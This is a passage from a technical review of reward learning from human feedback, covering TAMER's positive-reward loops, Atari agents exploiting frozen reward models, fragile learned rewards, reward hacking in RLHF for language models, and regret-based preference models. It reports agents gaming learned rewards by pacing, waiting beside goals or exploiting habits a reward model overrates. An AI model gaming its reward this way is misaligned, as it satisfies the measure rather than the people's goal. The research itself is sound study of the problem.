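A few years before the dog experiments, the computer scientists Brad Knox and Peter Stone found the same kind of loop while studying TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), their method for training an agent with approval and disapproval. *Training a Robot via Human Feedback* explains that the trainer's feedback is the only evaluation the agent gets. TAMER learns to predict the feedback for each action in each state. Because people take a moment to react, it spreads the feedback from each key press over the last few steps. It then chooses the action with the highest predicted feedback and ignores everything that might follow, which is equivalent to a discount factor of 0.

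Suppose a trainer clicks to approve whenever the corridor robot steps right, which gives it a reward of +1, and does nothing when it steps left. The run ends in cell 10, and the robot has reached cell 9.

| Choice in cell 9 | Return, discount factor 0 | Return, discount factor 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Step right into cell 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Step left, then right, and so on forever | 0 | 49.7 |

With a discount factor of 0, only the next click counts, so the robot steps right and finishes. With 0.99, it paces instead, because entering cell 10 brings one last click, while pacing brings a click on every second step, for a discounted total of 0.99 + 0.99³ + 0.99⁵ + ... = 49.7. The trainer would have to click 50 times when the robot arrives to make finishing the better choice. In this example, the robot starts to prefer pacing at a discount factor of about 0.62, well below the 0.9 or more that is usual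 when a programmer writes the reward.

A disapproving click, worth −1, for every step left would solve the problem, because a round trip would then earn slightly less than zero. But trainers usually give more reward than punishment. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone reviewed 46 people who had trained agents to play Tetris or to drive a simulated car up a hill. Forty-five gave more positive than negative reward in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear ten lines a game gave mostly positive reward. In an earlier experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal, 16 of 18 people gave more rewards than punishments in the first quarter of training, when the agent was usually at its worst.

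Knox and Stone first tested the consequences by training a new agent on the reward model of each of the 19 people who had trained the car, using various discount factors. At a discount factor of 0.99, 18 of the 19 models led to the worst possible performance, in which the car never reached the top within the time limit, and at 1 all 19 models did. The agents often drove well at first but got worse as they learned more. Yet every model predicted more reward per run for its agent at a discount factor of 1 than at 0.

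But these trainers had worked with a short-sighted agent, and might have given different feedback to a far-sighted one. In the second test, 42 people trained a robot in a small maze while it was already using the discount factor under study. Success fell steadily as the discount factor rose from 0 to 1. Some trainers tried to adapt, and one reported that the robot responded only to punishment, but 35 of the 42 resulting reward models still contained at least one profitable loop. The difference in success between discount factors of 0 and 1 is very unlikely to be chance. However, each discount factor had only seven to ten trainers, too few to show where training starts to fail, and the difference between 0 and 0.7 could easily be chance.

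### The repairs and their costs

The simplest fix is to keep the discount factor low, so the agent gives little weight to distant rewards. Knox and Stone found that everyone who had trained agents with human reward had done this, apparently without noticing the pattern. One project used a discount factor of 0.99, but its time steps lasted only five milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for about 13% of its value.

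The drawback is that the trainer has to teach the route step by step. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, point out that a short-sighted agent can learn which actions a trainer likes but not the goal those actions serve. If something blocks the usual route, an agent that knows where the goal is can plan a detour, while a short-sighted one has to wait for new feedback. A low discount factor also doesn't help with state training. If a person praises walking either way along the path equally, the next reward is the same in both directions.

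Knox and Stone's other fix is to let the rewards continue after a success. When the robot reaches the goal, it returns to the start, and the learning algorithm treats the session as one continuous run. In the corridor, a robot that always steps right then earns a click on every step. With a discount factor of 0.99, these clicks have a total value of 100, about twice that of pacing.

With this change, training in their maze generally succeeded at every discount factor below 1 that they tested. They describe the result at 0.99 as the first successful far-sighted learning from human reward. They also found evidence that far-sighted agents had learned something about where the goal was, not just the sequence of steps to reach it.

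Whether the repair works depends on how people distribute their approval. If the trainer clicks only for the last two steps, into cells 9 and 10, a robot in cell 9 can expect about 22 from repeatedly completing the circuit, but still earns 49.7 from pacing between cells 8 and 9. This is a realistic risk, since the teachers in the eight-day dog experiment gave larger rewards for steps closer to the house. The maze was also small enough for the agent to recalculate the value of every cell many times per step. When Knox and Stone used an agent that mostly updated the cells near its current position, as many algorithms for larger problems do, it performed worse even though the task continued after the goal.

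Feedback can be read as the advantage of an action, which is how much better the action is than some standard of comparison. When the standard is the best action available, this is called the optimal advantage, and it is zero for the best action and negative for all others. In the corridor, the optimal advantage matches the reward that potential-based shaping gave when the potential was the value of each cell. No loop can earn a positive total under this reward, because no step earns more than zero.

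Human praise doesn't have this zero point. A teacher who gives +0.5 for a correct step, where the optimal advantage is 0, recreates the loop for any agent that adds up the feedback. (Reward models trained on comparisons can go wrong in a similar way.)

COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), an algorithm from 2017, doesn't add up feedback this way. It takes praise to mean that an action was better than what the learner usually does in that state, and makes the action more likely. A scolding makes it less likely. The algorithm doesn't search for behaviour that will attract the most praise later. Its designers had found that people's feedback for the same action changes with how well the learner is already doing, which fits the way the dog's teachers gradually reduced their praise. They also used the algorithm to train a physical robot.

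COACH doesn't learn a separate reward model, so once training ends, the learner has a way of behaving but no record of the goal that it could use to plan a new route. The algorithm also needs feedback that reflects advantage, and the dog experiments suggest that human feedback does so only partly. Continuing to praise a step the dog has already mastered does little harm, since it reinforces what the dog would do anyway. Praising the dog for walking the wrong way along the path is worse, because COACH would make the wrong step more likely.

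## Atari agents that stopped just short of the reward

The people who trained the virtual dog and the maze robot judged single steps as they happened. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues at DeepMind and OpenAI instead used comparisons of short clips to train agents in nine Atari video games. A program that looked up the game's score made most of the comparisons, which makes it possible to separate human mistakes from problems that arise even with a perfectly consistent judge. Both occurred, and in two of the games an agent waited beside a reward without collecting it.

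### Nine games and two kinds of judge

The games were Beamrider, Breakout, Enduro, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Pong, Private Eye, Q\*bert and Seaquest. The researchers included Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because an agent exploring alone has great trouble scoring any points in them. Each agent therefore began by imitating an expert game tester, who had recorded three to nine playthroughs of each game. It then practised on its own while a reward model learned from comparisons of its play. The researchers blacked out the on-screen score so that the reward model could not read it.

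A clip lasted 25 steps, or about 1.7 seconds. The reward model took the last few frames of the screen as input, but not the agent's action, and returned one number. On the full schedule, it learned from 500 labelled pairs of clips at the start and another 6,300 spread over 50 million steps of play. Shorter schedules used 3,400, 1,700 or 1,133 labels. The software drew the clips at random because favouring those the reward model was uncertain about had brought no improvement.

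The scoring program chose the clip with more reward, or marked the pair equal if the rewards were the same. Ibarz and colleagues also hired contractors with no background in reinforcement learning and told them to judge only the outcome visible in the clips. At 750 labels an hour, the full schedule took a person about nine hours. In some runs, the software added 1,000 labels automatically by pairing clips of the agent's early play with random clips of the expert's play and recording the expert's clip as better.

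The method beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. The table compares the average scores of agents that used both the program's labels and the automatic ones with those of agents that trained on the real score using the same algorithm.

| Game | Trained on the learned reward | Trained on the real score |
|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 1,200 | 1,930 |
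| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 |

Agents trained on the real score had an advantage in this comparison because they received a reward at every step, while labels covered less than 1% of the other agents' play. Even so, the agents trained on the learned reward did well in Private Eye and respectably in Montezuma's Revenge, two games with very sparse rewards.

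### A finished reward model and a new agent

Ibarz and colleagues then took a reward model from a successful run of each game, stopped updating it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the first in any game, even though the first had to learn while its reward model was still poor. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agent did much worse. As training went on, the predicted reward rose sharply while the real score collapsed.

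Marklund and colleagues describe what agents did in two of these games. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to use a ladder to reach a key, but it climbed to the top rung and stayed there. In Private Eye, the agent has to jump up to a window to catch a suspect. It moved left and right below the window and sometimes jumped, but missed. Marklund and colleagues attribute the waiting to reward-value conflation, but treat a reward for almost catching the suspect as a separate phenomenon.

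These are most likely the agents trained on frozen reward models, since Ibarz and colleagues use videos of them to illustrate the loopholes those agents found.

### Who labelled the clips

Conflation in a learned reward normally starts with a judge who looks ahead, so it matters whether people or the program labelled the clips for the frozen models. Ibarz and colleagues do not say directly, but the evidence strongly suggests that the program did. They took each frozen model from the best of several runs, and they had only one human-labelled run to evaluate in each game. They also chose successful runs, and the human-labelled run in Montezuma's Revenge failed. Finally, they list badly timed rewards among their observations about the program's labels, and cite the frozen-model experiment as a case where agents exploited those rewards.

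The program counted only the points scored within a clip, so it rated two clips without points as equal, even if one ended with the agent on the top rung and the other showed it standing in a corner. The agent's waiting on the ladder therefore can't be the result of a judge expecting it to go on and take the key. Asking annotators to ignore what might happen after a clip would not have prevented the waiting, because the program already scored clips that way.

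The automatic labels could have had a similar effect to foresight. They ranked the expert's clips higher even when no points were scored in them, and an expert passes through the places that lead to points. If the frozen models also learned from these labels, about 1,000 of their 7,800 labels rewarded the agent for being where an expert would be. The automatic labels helped most in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, so the best runs of those games may well have used them. The frozen models failed in the same three games, but that could be because points are hard to reach in all three.

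### Fourteen useful labels in 6,800

Suppose one clip in 1,000 shows the goal. Of 6,800 random pairs, about 14 will then contain exactly one such clip and give direct evidence of the goal's worth. If nothing else in the game scores points, all the other pairs are ties.

Ibarz and colleagues found that their annotators also mislabelled 5% to 10% of pairs, which would be 340 to 680 labels on the full schedule. One of the 14 useful labels would probably be wrong. If mistakes are as common among ties, hundreds more labels would favour one uneventful stretch of play over another. Such errors largely cancel out for scenes that appear in many clips, but a scene that appears in only a few can end up with a high reward by chance. When the researchers added errors to the program's labels at these rates, the agents' performance fell only slightly in most games but sharply in Montezuma's Revenge.

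The usual check on a reward model, how well it predicts the labels, barely reveals the problem. The lowest possible penalty for a tie is 0.693, which the model gets by predicting even odds. A model that assigns zero reward to every frame gets 0.693 on all 6,800 pairs. A model that ranks the 14 goal pairs perfectly and predicts even odds on the rest averages 0.692. Missing the goal entirely therefore raises the average penalty by only about 0.2%.

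The measured penalties fit this calculation. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the reward model's penalty was fairly close to the minimum, but both frozen models failed. In Enduro, a driving game, the penalty was more than four times the minimum, yet the agents played better than people. Enduro gives points continuously for speed, so two nearly identical clips may differ by a single point. The reward model could not distinguish such clips, but it learned to recognise crashes, which matter much more.

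One clip in 1,000 is only an illustration. The real share changes as the agent improves, and it can be zero. Agents that learned from comparisons alone, without the expert's recordings, made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye.

### Reward on the frames before the event

Since a label constrains only a clip's total, the reward can settle on frames shortly before the event that earned it.

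Suppose the agent stands on the top rung and takes the key five steps later, a third of a second in game time. The true reward is 1 for the key and 0 for the rung, but a reward model gives 1 for the rung and 0 for the key. A 25-step clip that includes the moment with the key can start at any of 25 points, and 20 of those clips also include the moment on the rung. For these 20, the wrong model gives the right total. Of the 14 useful labels, about 11 would therefore fit both models, and only about three would show the key without the rung. About as many clips from the same climbs would show the rung without the key. The model would have to learn the timing of the reward from these six or so labels, some of which may be wrong.

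A penalty used in training probably made this worse. To keep the reward model from overfitting, Ibarz and colleagues penalized the square of each predicted reward. A reward of 1 on a single frame adds a penalty of 1. Spreading that reward over five frames at 0.2 each keeps the clip's total the same but adds a penalty of only 0.2 (five times 0.04). Unless the labels clearly favour the single frame, training therefore pushes the model to spread the reward out. The researchers did not measure how much this contributed.

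Spreading a reward of 1 evenly over five frames makes almost no difference to an agent that keeps moving. With these agents' discount factor of 0.99, the moving agent still collects just under 1. But an agent that stops on one of those frames collects 0.2 at every step, for a discounted total of 20.

Ibarz and colleagues compared the learned and true rewards over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps and generally found closer agreement over the longer stretches. This is what one would expect if the learned rewards were about the right size but slightly mistimed. However, the comparison used play from agents that had already trained successfully. Such an agent goes on from the rung to the key, so the comparison doesn't measure how much reward it would collect by staying on the rung.

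### Ten points, eleven points and a hundred

Like people's answers, the program's labels did not show how much better one clip was than the other. Compared with a 10-point clip, a 100-point clip and an 11-point clip would get the same label. Ibarz and colleagues note that the reward model can learn the difference only if its training comparisons happen to include scores in between.

If clips score 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100, the model has to fit a gap between each score and the next, and these gaps add up. If clips only score 0, 10 or 100, the model can predict every label correctly while placing 100 no further above 10 than 10 is above 0. This is a particular problem for rare goals, which are often worth far more than anything else an agent can earn, with no scores in between.

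In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, shoots enemies and rescues divers by bringing them to the surface. A full load of divers earns far more than an enemy does, but the learned reward did not capture the difference. The agent stayed underwater and kept shooting, and scored about 500 points, compared with 12,400 for the agent trained on the real score. It failed partly because the researchers had hidden the ends of games and replaced them with a small penalty, which the agent could more than offset with the extra shooting time it gained by never surfacing.

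Later methods try to infer the strength of a preference from other evidence. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses signals such as response time, since people tend to choose faster when their preference is strong. Some people are faster than others, so the method ranks choices only within a group, such as all the choices made by one annotator. It then trains the reward model to put a larger gap between two items when the annotator chose between them more quickly. With simulated choices and response times, it matched the standard comparison model using 61% to 83% as much data.

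A single ranking of this kind can show that the preference for 100 over 10 is stronger than the preference for 11 over 10, though not how much stronger. Enough rankings can in principle determine the relative sizes. But the method still needs comparisons that include the goal, so it doesn't help when hardly any clips show it.

### What the human annotators rewarded

The contractors were told to judge only outcomes, but their labels show that they also liked clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. This preference created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", places where the agent got stuck repeating something useless, although rewarding exploration might be expected to help in games where points are hard to find. Like the dog's trainers, the contractors looked ahead, but the agent collected the reward for seeming to explore without going any further.

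In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors also marked down clips in which the agent died, although the game's score does not penalise death. The agent became passive, because staying still avoided most dangers and the rare points for progress did not outweigh the risk of dying on the way. Disliking a death is reasonable, and the contractors may have wanted something different from what the score measures, but their labels did not show how many deaths they would accept for the agent to get a key.

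The problem was different in Pong and Breakout, where the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points. The agent sometimes let the ball drop because the restart gave it an easy hit. In Beamrider, however, agents did better with the contractors' labels than with the program's, and the researchers think accidental shaping probably helped.

These comparisons between people and the program are not quite fair. The program labelled new clips after every round of 100,000 steps, while people labelled them about every six hours, or every 12 rounds, so an agent with human judges could follow a faulty reward for much longer before anyone corrected it. Labelling errors also account for part of the poor result in Montezuma's Revenge.

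### Correcting the reward while the agent learns

Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when they froze the reward model. They conclude that a person who keeps giving feedback during training can prevent this hacking in Atari games. An agent that finds a loophole soon produces many clips of itself using it, and the annotator can then mark those clips as bad.

In the ladder example, if an agent spends half its time on the top rung, about half of all new pairs will include exactly one clip of it there. The exploit therefore makes a once rare and ambiguous scene one of the most common in the comparisons. If the agent scores points in the other clip, the program prefers that clip. If the other clip is uneventful, the program labels the pair a tie, which pushes the rung's reward down toward that of the uneventful scene.

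The correction takes longer late in training. The schedule started at roughly 50 labels per round and fell to about five by the end, and the reward model trained on all the old labels along with the new ones. If an agent finds a loophole in the last rounds, the reward model might get two or three relevant labels a round, compared with several thousand unrelated ones. The researchers saw scores drop temporarily while the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained errors, but the agents recovered.

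*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a 2018 research agenda, makes the same case for feedback during training. It calls reward hacking "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling". It says a better reward model can in principle remove such loopholes, but leaves open whether this is achievable in practice.

### Training new agents on old rewards

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), McKinney, Krueger and colleagues tested the reward model that such a process produces. Like the earlier team, they trained one agent together with a reward model, then froze the model and trained new agents on it. All the labels came from simulated judges.

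Their main task was HalfCheetah, in which a simulated robot earns reward mostly for running fast. Each reward model learned from 2,000 comparisons, but the researchers varied how long the first agent practised between rounds of labelling. For each amount of practice, they trained ten reward models, then trained five new agents on each model. More practice made the first agent better but the new agents worse.

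McKinney and colleagues suggest that the longer practice narrowed the range of clips. After 1 million steps of practice, the clips ranged from poor running to good, but after 8 million nearly all of them showed good running. A reward model trained on few clips of a beginner improving may give a beginner poor guidance. This is almost the reverse of the ladder problem, since the reward fails far from the goal instead of right beside it. But both reward models were accurate only for the behaviour that the first agent showed.

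A second test used a grid with two rooms and rewarded the agent for staying in one of them. The first agent seldom left that room, so the labels contained little information about the other, and some reward models assigned high rewards to its cells by chance. New agents trained on a single reward model varied widely in performance, and many earned almost no true reward. When the researchers averaged five reward models, the chance errors shrank and every new agent did at least as well as the first agent. The first agents performed about equally well with one model or five, so the usual evaluation would have shown no difference.

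Sparse goals did not always cause trouble. In a third test, the agent started in one corner of a 10-by-10 grid and earned a reward only in another corner. New agents trained on the frozen reward did slightly better than the original agents, and longer practice by the original agents didn't harm the new ones. Although only one cell gave a reward, many clips probably showed the agent reaching it once it had learned the way, because the goal was nine steps from the start and each clip lasted 30 steps. This suggests that how often the labelled clips show the goal matters most.

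These results are consistent with the finding that feedback during training kept the Atari agents on course, since the first agents in HalfCheetah also did well. But they limit what one can conclude from the Atari agents' success, because a reward model may be good enough to guide one agent under constant correction without being a usable description of the goal. McKinney and colleagues accept that this may not matter to someone who needs only the first agent and can throw the reward away. It matters a good deal to someone who wants to train a better algorithm on the same reward later. They also caution that their tasks are simple, and that the failures in Atari may have a different cause.

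### Later attempts to close the loopholes

The Atari and HalfCheetah experiments used small networks and are now several years old, but later work has tried similar repairs on other systems.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes a method that learns a correction to a human-written reward. Each round trains an agent on the current reward and compares its complete runs with those of a reference agent, which need not be very good. An agent that has found a loophole therefore appears in the comparisons straight away. A complete run also shows whether the agent ever took the key, which a 1.7-second clip may not. When the written reward ranks two runs wrongly, the method favours lowering the reward of the worse run over raising that of the better one. The method needed far fewer comparisons than learning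 a reward from scratch. On benchmark tasks that bring out reward hacking, it consistently matched or beat the other methods tested.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested whether repeated rounds of fresh feedback solve the problem for language models. A large reward model stood in for the human judges and labelled new answers in each of four rounds. The gap between the learned reward and the large model's scores narrowed from round to round, but the gains levelled off after about three. Some over-optimisation (pushing a learned reward past the point where it tracks the true one) remained after the fourth. The best results came from keeping all the earlier labels and restarting the language model from its original state each round. Models that continued from the previous round had trouble recovering from earlier over-optimisation, whereas the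 Atari agents' drops in score were temporary.

Adding many labels at once did not work either in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026). They trained a language model to write replies in counselling conversations, using a reward model based on the preferences of clinical psychologists. They then listed the habits that the language model had learned to exploit, such as asking several questions at once, and added about 15,000 comparisons against those habits to the original 30,000 or so. In a new training run with the updated reward model, reply quality, measured by a separate benchmark, again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing, and most of the exploited habits were new.

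Software, rather than people, chose the preferred replies for the added labels. It picked them from replies that the old reward model already scored highly, so it may have passed on some of that model's errors. Correction during training did help. Every five training steps, another language model checked recent replies for habits that the reward model seemed to score highly and wrote penalties for them. With these changing penalties, the average benchmark score late in training was 3.84, compared with 3.39 for the reward model alone.

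## Delivery routes judged by what a mistake costs

The program that labelled most of the Atari clips counted only the points scored in them, but a person watching a clip also sees where it starts and where it is heading. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues proposed that people compare clips by how far each one falls short of the best possible behaviour. They tested this on people who judged a delivery van's routes. They later worked out what a reward model learns if people do judge this way but its designers assume they don't.

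### Two ways to judge a clip

The difference shows in a corridor where each time step subtracts 1 from the robot's total reward. The prize in cell 10 is now worth 20, and the robot can also wait where it is. Later rewards count in full. A robot that steps right from cell 9 gets 20 − 1 = 19, and the total falls by 1 for each cell further back, down to 11 in cell 1.

The robot walks from cell 5 to cell 7 in clip 1 and from cell 5 to cell 3 in clip 2. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the standard model predicts that people are equally likely to pick either, but most people would surely pick clip 1.

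Knox and colleagues score a clip by its regret instead:

regret = V(first state) − [partial return + V(last state)]

V is the value of a state if the robot behaves as well as possible from there on. Clip 1 has a regret of 15 − (−2 + 17), or 0, because the robot made no mistake. Clip 2 has a regret of 15 − (−2 + 13), or 4, the cost of two steps in the wrong direction and two more to make up for them. The choice formula stays the same, except that regret counts against a clip:

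P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(−regret 1) / (exp(−regret 1) + exp(−regret 2))

It gives 98% for these two clips. In another of the paper's examples, one car is speeding toward a brick wall and another escapes a crash with a scrape. The standard model rates the speeding car higher because that car has not yet received a penalty.

When chance plays a part, the first formula would count good luck as good judgment. The general version averages out luck by adding up the optimal advantage A of each action, which is zero for the best action and negative for any other:

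regret = −[A(first action) + A(second action) + …]

By this measure, buying a lottery ticket at bad odds is a mistake even if the ticket wins. When no outcome depends on chance, the two formulas give the same result.

When people judge clips by regret, a clip no longer has to show the prize to carry information about it, because the prize's location determines which steps are mistakes. But a clip that does show the prize is no longer preferred over a clip of other correct steps. Walking from cell 8 into cell 10 and walking from cell 2 to cell 4 both have a regret of 0, so the model predicts a tie. The answers don't reveal the size of the prize either. If it were worth 20,000, the value of every cell before it would rise by the same amount, and no regret would change. The size matters only where reaching the prize involves a tradeoff, such as a risk on the way.

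### The delivery study

Knox and colleagues recruited 143 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to compare clips of a van moving on a ten-by-ten grid. The van earns 50 for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ends the run. Each move costs 1 on ordinary road and 2 on brick, while a coin adds 1 and a roadblock subtracts 1. Participants learned these amounts as dollars gained or lost and practised driving the van. Each then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, most of them three moves long.

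The researchers discarded answers from 58 people who did poorly on a quiz about the task and from 35 who at least once preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. This left 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. The table shows the average loss for predicting these comparisons, calculated as in reward model training, so lower is better.

| Model of how people choose | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| Even odds for every pair | 0.693 |
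| Partial return | 0.620 |
| Regret | 0.573 |
| Adjustable weights on start value, rewards and end value | 0.548 |

Regret predicted the choices better than partial return, but neither predicted them well. A model would score about 0.57 if it gave every preferred clip a probability of 56%. In the last row, where the weight on the rewards inside the clip is set to 1, the fitted weights are 0.94 for the value of the last state and −0.53 for the value of the first state. Regret would require 1 and −1, and partial return would require 0 for both. The participants therefore looked ahead almost as much as the regret model assumes, but gave the value of the starting position only about half the weight it assumes.

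The gap between the two models depends partly on the pairs chosen, because the researchers deliberately included many on which the models disagree. The participants also knew the exact rewards, which people who train a real system usually don't. However, the best route was hard to see from most cells, which should have counted against a model that assumes people can recognise it.

The researchers then learned rewards from batches of these answers and computed the best driving under each reward. Both models always led to nearly optimal driving with batches of about 180 comparisons or more, but the regret model did so more often with batches of about 18 to 90.

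The partial-return model succeeded because the researchers had added clips to help it. In these clips, the van reached the end of its run early and the remaining moves were blank. On a scale where random driving scores 0 and the best driving scores 1, the reward this model learned without the clips scored −12.7, while the regret model scored 0.999 on the same data. The score of −12.7 is consistent with a van that never ends its run and keeps paying for fuel.

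### What unlimited comparisons can reveal

More data would not necessarily have solved this. Suppose people repeatedly compare every possible pair of clips of a given length and choose exactly as one of the two models predicts. Knox and colleagues prove that if people follow the regret model, any reward that best fits their answers has the same best policies as the true reward. Clips without a mistake have a regret of 0 and rank above all others, so the answers show which actions are best in every state.

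Partial return offers no such guarantee in three settings. One is when people always choose the clip with the higher total, without error. Suppose a safe action earns 0, while a gamble is equally likely to win 11 or lose 10. The gamble is worth taking, but it would not be if the win were 9. People give identical answers in both cases, because they rank winning above the safe action and the safe action above losing. The same can happen without chance. An exit that loses 10 in one step is worse than one that loses 4 in each of two steps, but better than one that loses 6 in each of two steps. Yet if clips last one step, people prefer a step of the longer exit in both cases, because it loses less than 10.

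Knox and colleagues used a simulation to show how this can hide a large reward. Their grids had a safe exit worth 50 and risky exits worth either 1,000 or −50 with equal probability, so the risky exits were far better on average. They generated 3,000 comparisons for each of ten grids, using each model to produce its own answers. The regret model led to nearly optimal behaviour in all ten grids, and the partial-return model in none. Adding the usual randomness to the answers did not help the partial-return model, presumably because a simulated judge almost never makes a mistake when the rewards are so far apart.

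Partial return can also fail when runs may end at different times, because comparisons between equally long clips don't determine the reward's zero point. Regret avoids this problem, since any constant added to each step's reward that changes the best behaviour also changes which actions are mistakes.

The remaining setting is single-step clips, which are typical in language model training. The discount factor doesn't affect the total reward of a single step, so the answers contain no information about it. But the best behaviour under a given reward can depend on the discount factor.

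These results are compatible with the proof in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that comparisons can reveal the whole reward. That proof assumes the discount factor is known and allows clips of different lengths. It also depends on people making errors. The paper shows that, for some tasks, error-free answers establish little more than the order of the step rewards and which of them are zero.

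Observed behaviour can leave more about the reward undetermined than comparisons do. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved exactly which rewards such data can never distinguish. If the observed agent takes all of the best actions and no others, the data fit every reward with the same best actions. In one standard model of an imperfect agent, the agent is more likely to take better actions but doesn't always do so. Two rewards lead to the same behaviour in this model if they differ by potential-based shaping, or by moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its average. This ambiguity doesn't affect which policy is best in the same environment. But if the discount factor or the effects of actions change even slightly, two rewards that fit the data equally well can be as far apart as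 the researchers' measure allows. In the original corridor, with its prize of 1, adding 0.5 for every ordinary step and 5 for the last one was harmless at a discount factor of 0.9. At 0.99, wandering earns 50 and entering cell 10 earns 6, so a robot trained on this reward never enters.

### A reward without the prize

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens if people judge by regret while the training software uses the standard partial-return model. Both models give each step of a clip a number, add up the numbers and put the totals into the same choice formula. The number is the reward in the standard model and the optimal advantage in the regret model. The software fits the numbers to best predict people's answers, so if people judge by regret, it learns the optimal advantage, which the engineers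 then use as a reward.

The table shows the result for the corridor with a prize of 20 and a cost of 1 per time step.

| Step | True reward | Optimal advantage | Optimal advantage plus 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward, from cell 8 to cell 9 | −1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Into the prize, from cell 9 to cell 10 | 19 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Waiting in cell 8 | −1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Back, from cell 8 to cell 7 | −1 | −2 | −0.5 |

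The optimal advantage of a step is its reward plus the value of the new cell, minus the value of the old one. Going forward from cell 8 gives −1 + 19 − 18 = 0. Waiting there gives −1 + 18 − 18 = −1, and going back gives −1 + 17 − 18 = −2. The step into cell 10 earns 19 and ends the run, so its advantage is 19 + 0 − 19 = 0. The learned reward therefore doesn't distinguish taking the prize from any other step forward.

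A robot trained with the optimal advantage as its reward still behaves correctly, as it did with the equivalent potential-based shaping. No step scores above 0 and every cell has a step that scores 0, so the robot gets the highest total, 0, only if it never makes a mistake. Knox and colleagues prove that the best policies under the exact optimal advantage are also the best under the true reward.

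Without a step penalty or discounting, waiting would also score 0, so the learned reward would not discourage the robot from waiting forever.

### When the zero point is wrong

A real reward model learns only an approximation. Its most dangerous error is in the constant added to the reward at each step, which comparisons of equally long clips cannot determine. The answers to those comparisons therefore fit the last two columns of the table equally well.

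Under the last column, a robot that walks from cell 8 to the prize earns 1.5 twice, or 3, and the run ends. A robot that waits in cell 8 earns as much in six time steps and can keep earning forever. A robot can also earn 1 per round trip by pacing between cells 8 and 9. Any constant above 1 has this effect in the corridor, because it more than cancels the penalty for idling. The dog's trainers created the same kind of loop by praising single actions, but here the loop can appear even if every human judgment is correct.

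Adding a negative constant to the learned scores can make the robot end the run too soon. Suppose there is a pit next to cell 1 that carries a penalty of 50 and ends the run. Jumping in has an advantage of −1 − 50 − 11, or −62. If the learned scores are all 10 too low, jumping scores −72 while the nine correct steps to the prize total −90, so the robot jumps.

To test how often such errors matter, Knox and colleagues used 30 small random grids and simulated judges who followed regret. They compared agents that used the learned function as a reward with agents that took the highest-scoring action in each cell. When the clips never included time after the end of a run, the agents that used the function as a reward did much worse, while the others were hardly affected because a constant does not change which action scores highest.

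A longer version of the paper, by Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), reports 1,080 more runs in 90 grids. The two kinds of agent performed differently in only 75 runs. The researchers had predicted which kind would do better from the loop with the highest total reward under the learned reward function. An agent that adds up rewards never finishes if that total is positive and always finishes if it is negative. The prediction was right in 73 of the 75 runs, and in the other two both agents did nearly as well as possible. But the researchers could not explain what makes the best loop's total positive or negative, so an engineer can't rely on getting the right sign.

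In 100 other grids, the mistake helped agents learn faster than they did from the true reward, because the learned advantage already contained guidance for every step. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may explain why the standard method has worked well in practice even though it describes human judgments poorly.

### Proposed repairs

One repair in the delivery study is to add clips that continue past the end of a run, where the reward is fixed at 0. Suppose one clip shows the robot taking the prize, followed by two blank steps, and another shows three correct steps elsewhere. A judge who follows regret calls them equal. If every real step scored 1.5, the totals would be 1.5 and 4.5, and the model would predict a 95% preference for the second clip. Training the model to match the judge therefore pushes that constant score back toward 0. In the experiments, the added clips brought the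 best score in each state closer to 0 but not all the way, and some bias for or against finishing remained.

The repair also assumes that people place no value on the time after a run ends. Someone who thinks a van can start its next delivery after finishing the first will judge differently. Other researchers have also settled the constant, by rescaling the rewards or forcing all runs to the same length, but Knox and colleagues point out that those researchers don't discuss what these methods assume about people's wishes.

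Engineers could instead subtract each state's highest score from all the scores in that state, so that the best action always gets 0. In the 90 small grids, this removed every difference between the two kinds of agent. Knox and colleagues still advise against it. If people do judge by partial return, the subtraction destroys a correct reward, including the distinction between a step that takes the prize and one that only approaches it.

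The simplest option is to treat the learned function as an advantage and always take the highest-scoring action. This needs no further reinforcement learning and did best in the tests. But the function encodes which step is right from each cell, not where the prize is. If the prize moves to cell 1, the true reward changes in only two places, but the learned advantage becomes wrong for nearly every step.

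An engineer who needs a reward that still works after such changes can learn one with the regret model. This is harder, because regret depends on the best possible behaviour, which changes whenever the estimated reward changes. In the delivery study, the researchers avoided recalculating that behaviour each time by computing 70 policies in advance and estimating each state's value from the best of them. That was practical for a reward with six components, but they acknowledge that larger tasks would need better approximations. The regret model is also less robust when its assumptions are wrong. In simulations, it did worse on answers generated by partial return than the partial-return model did on answers generated by regret.

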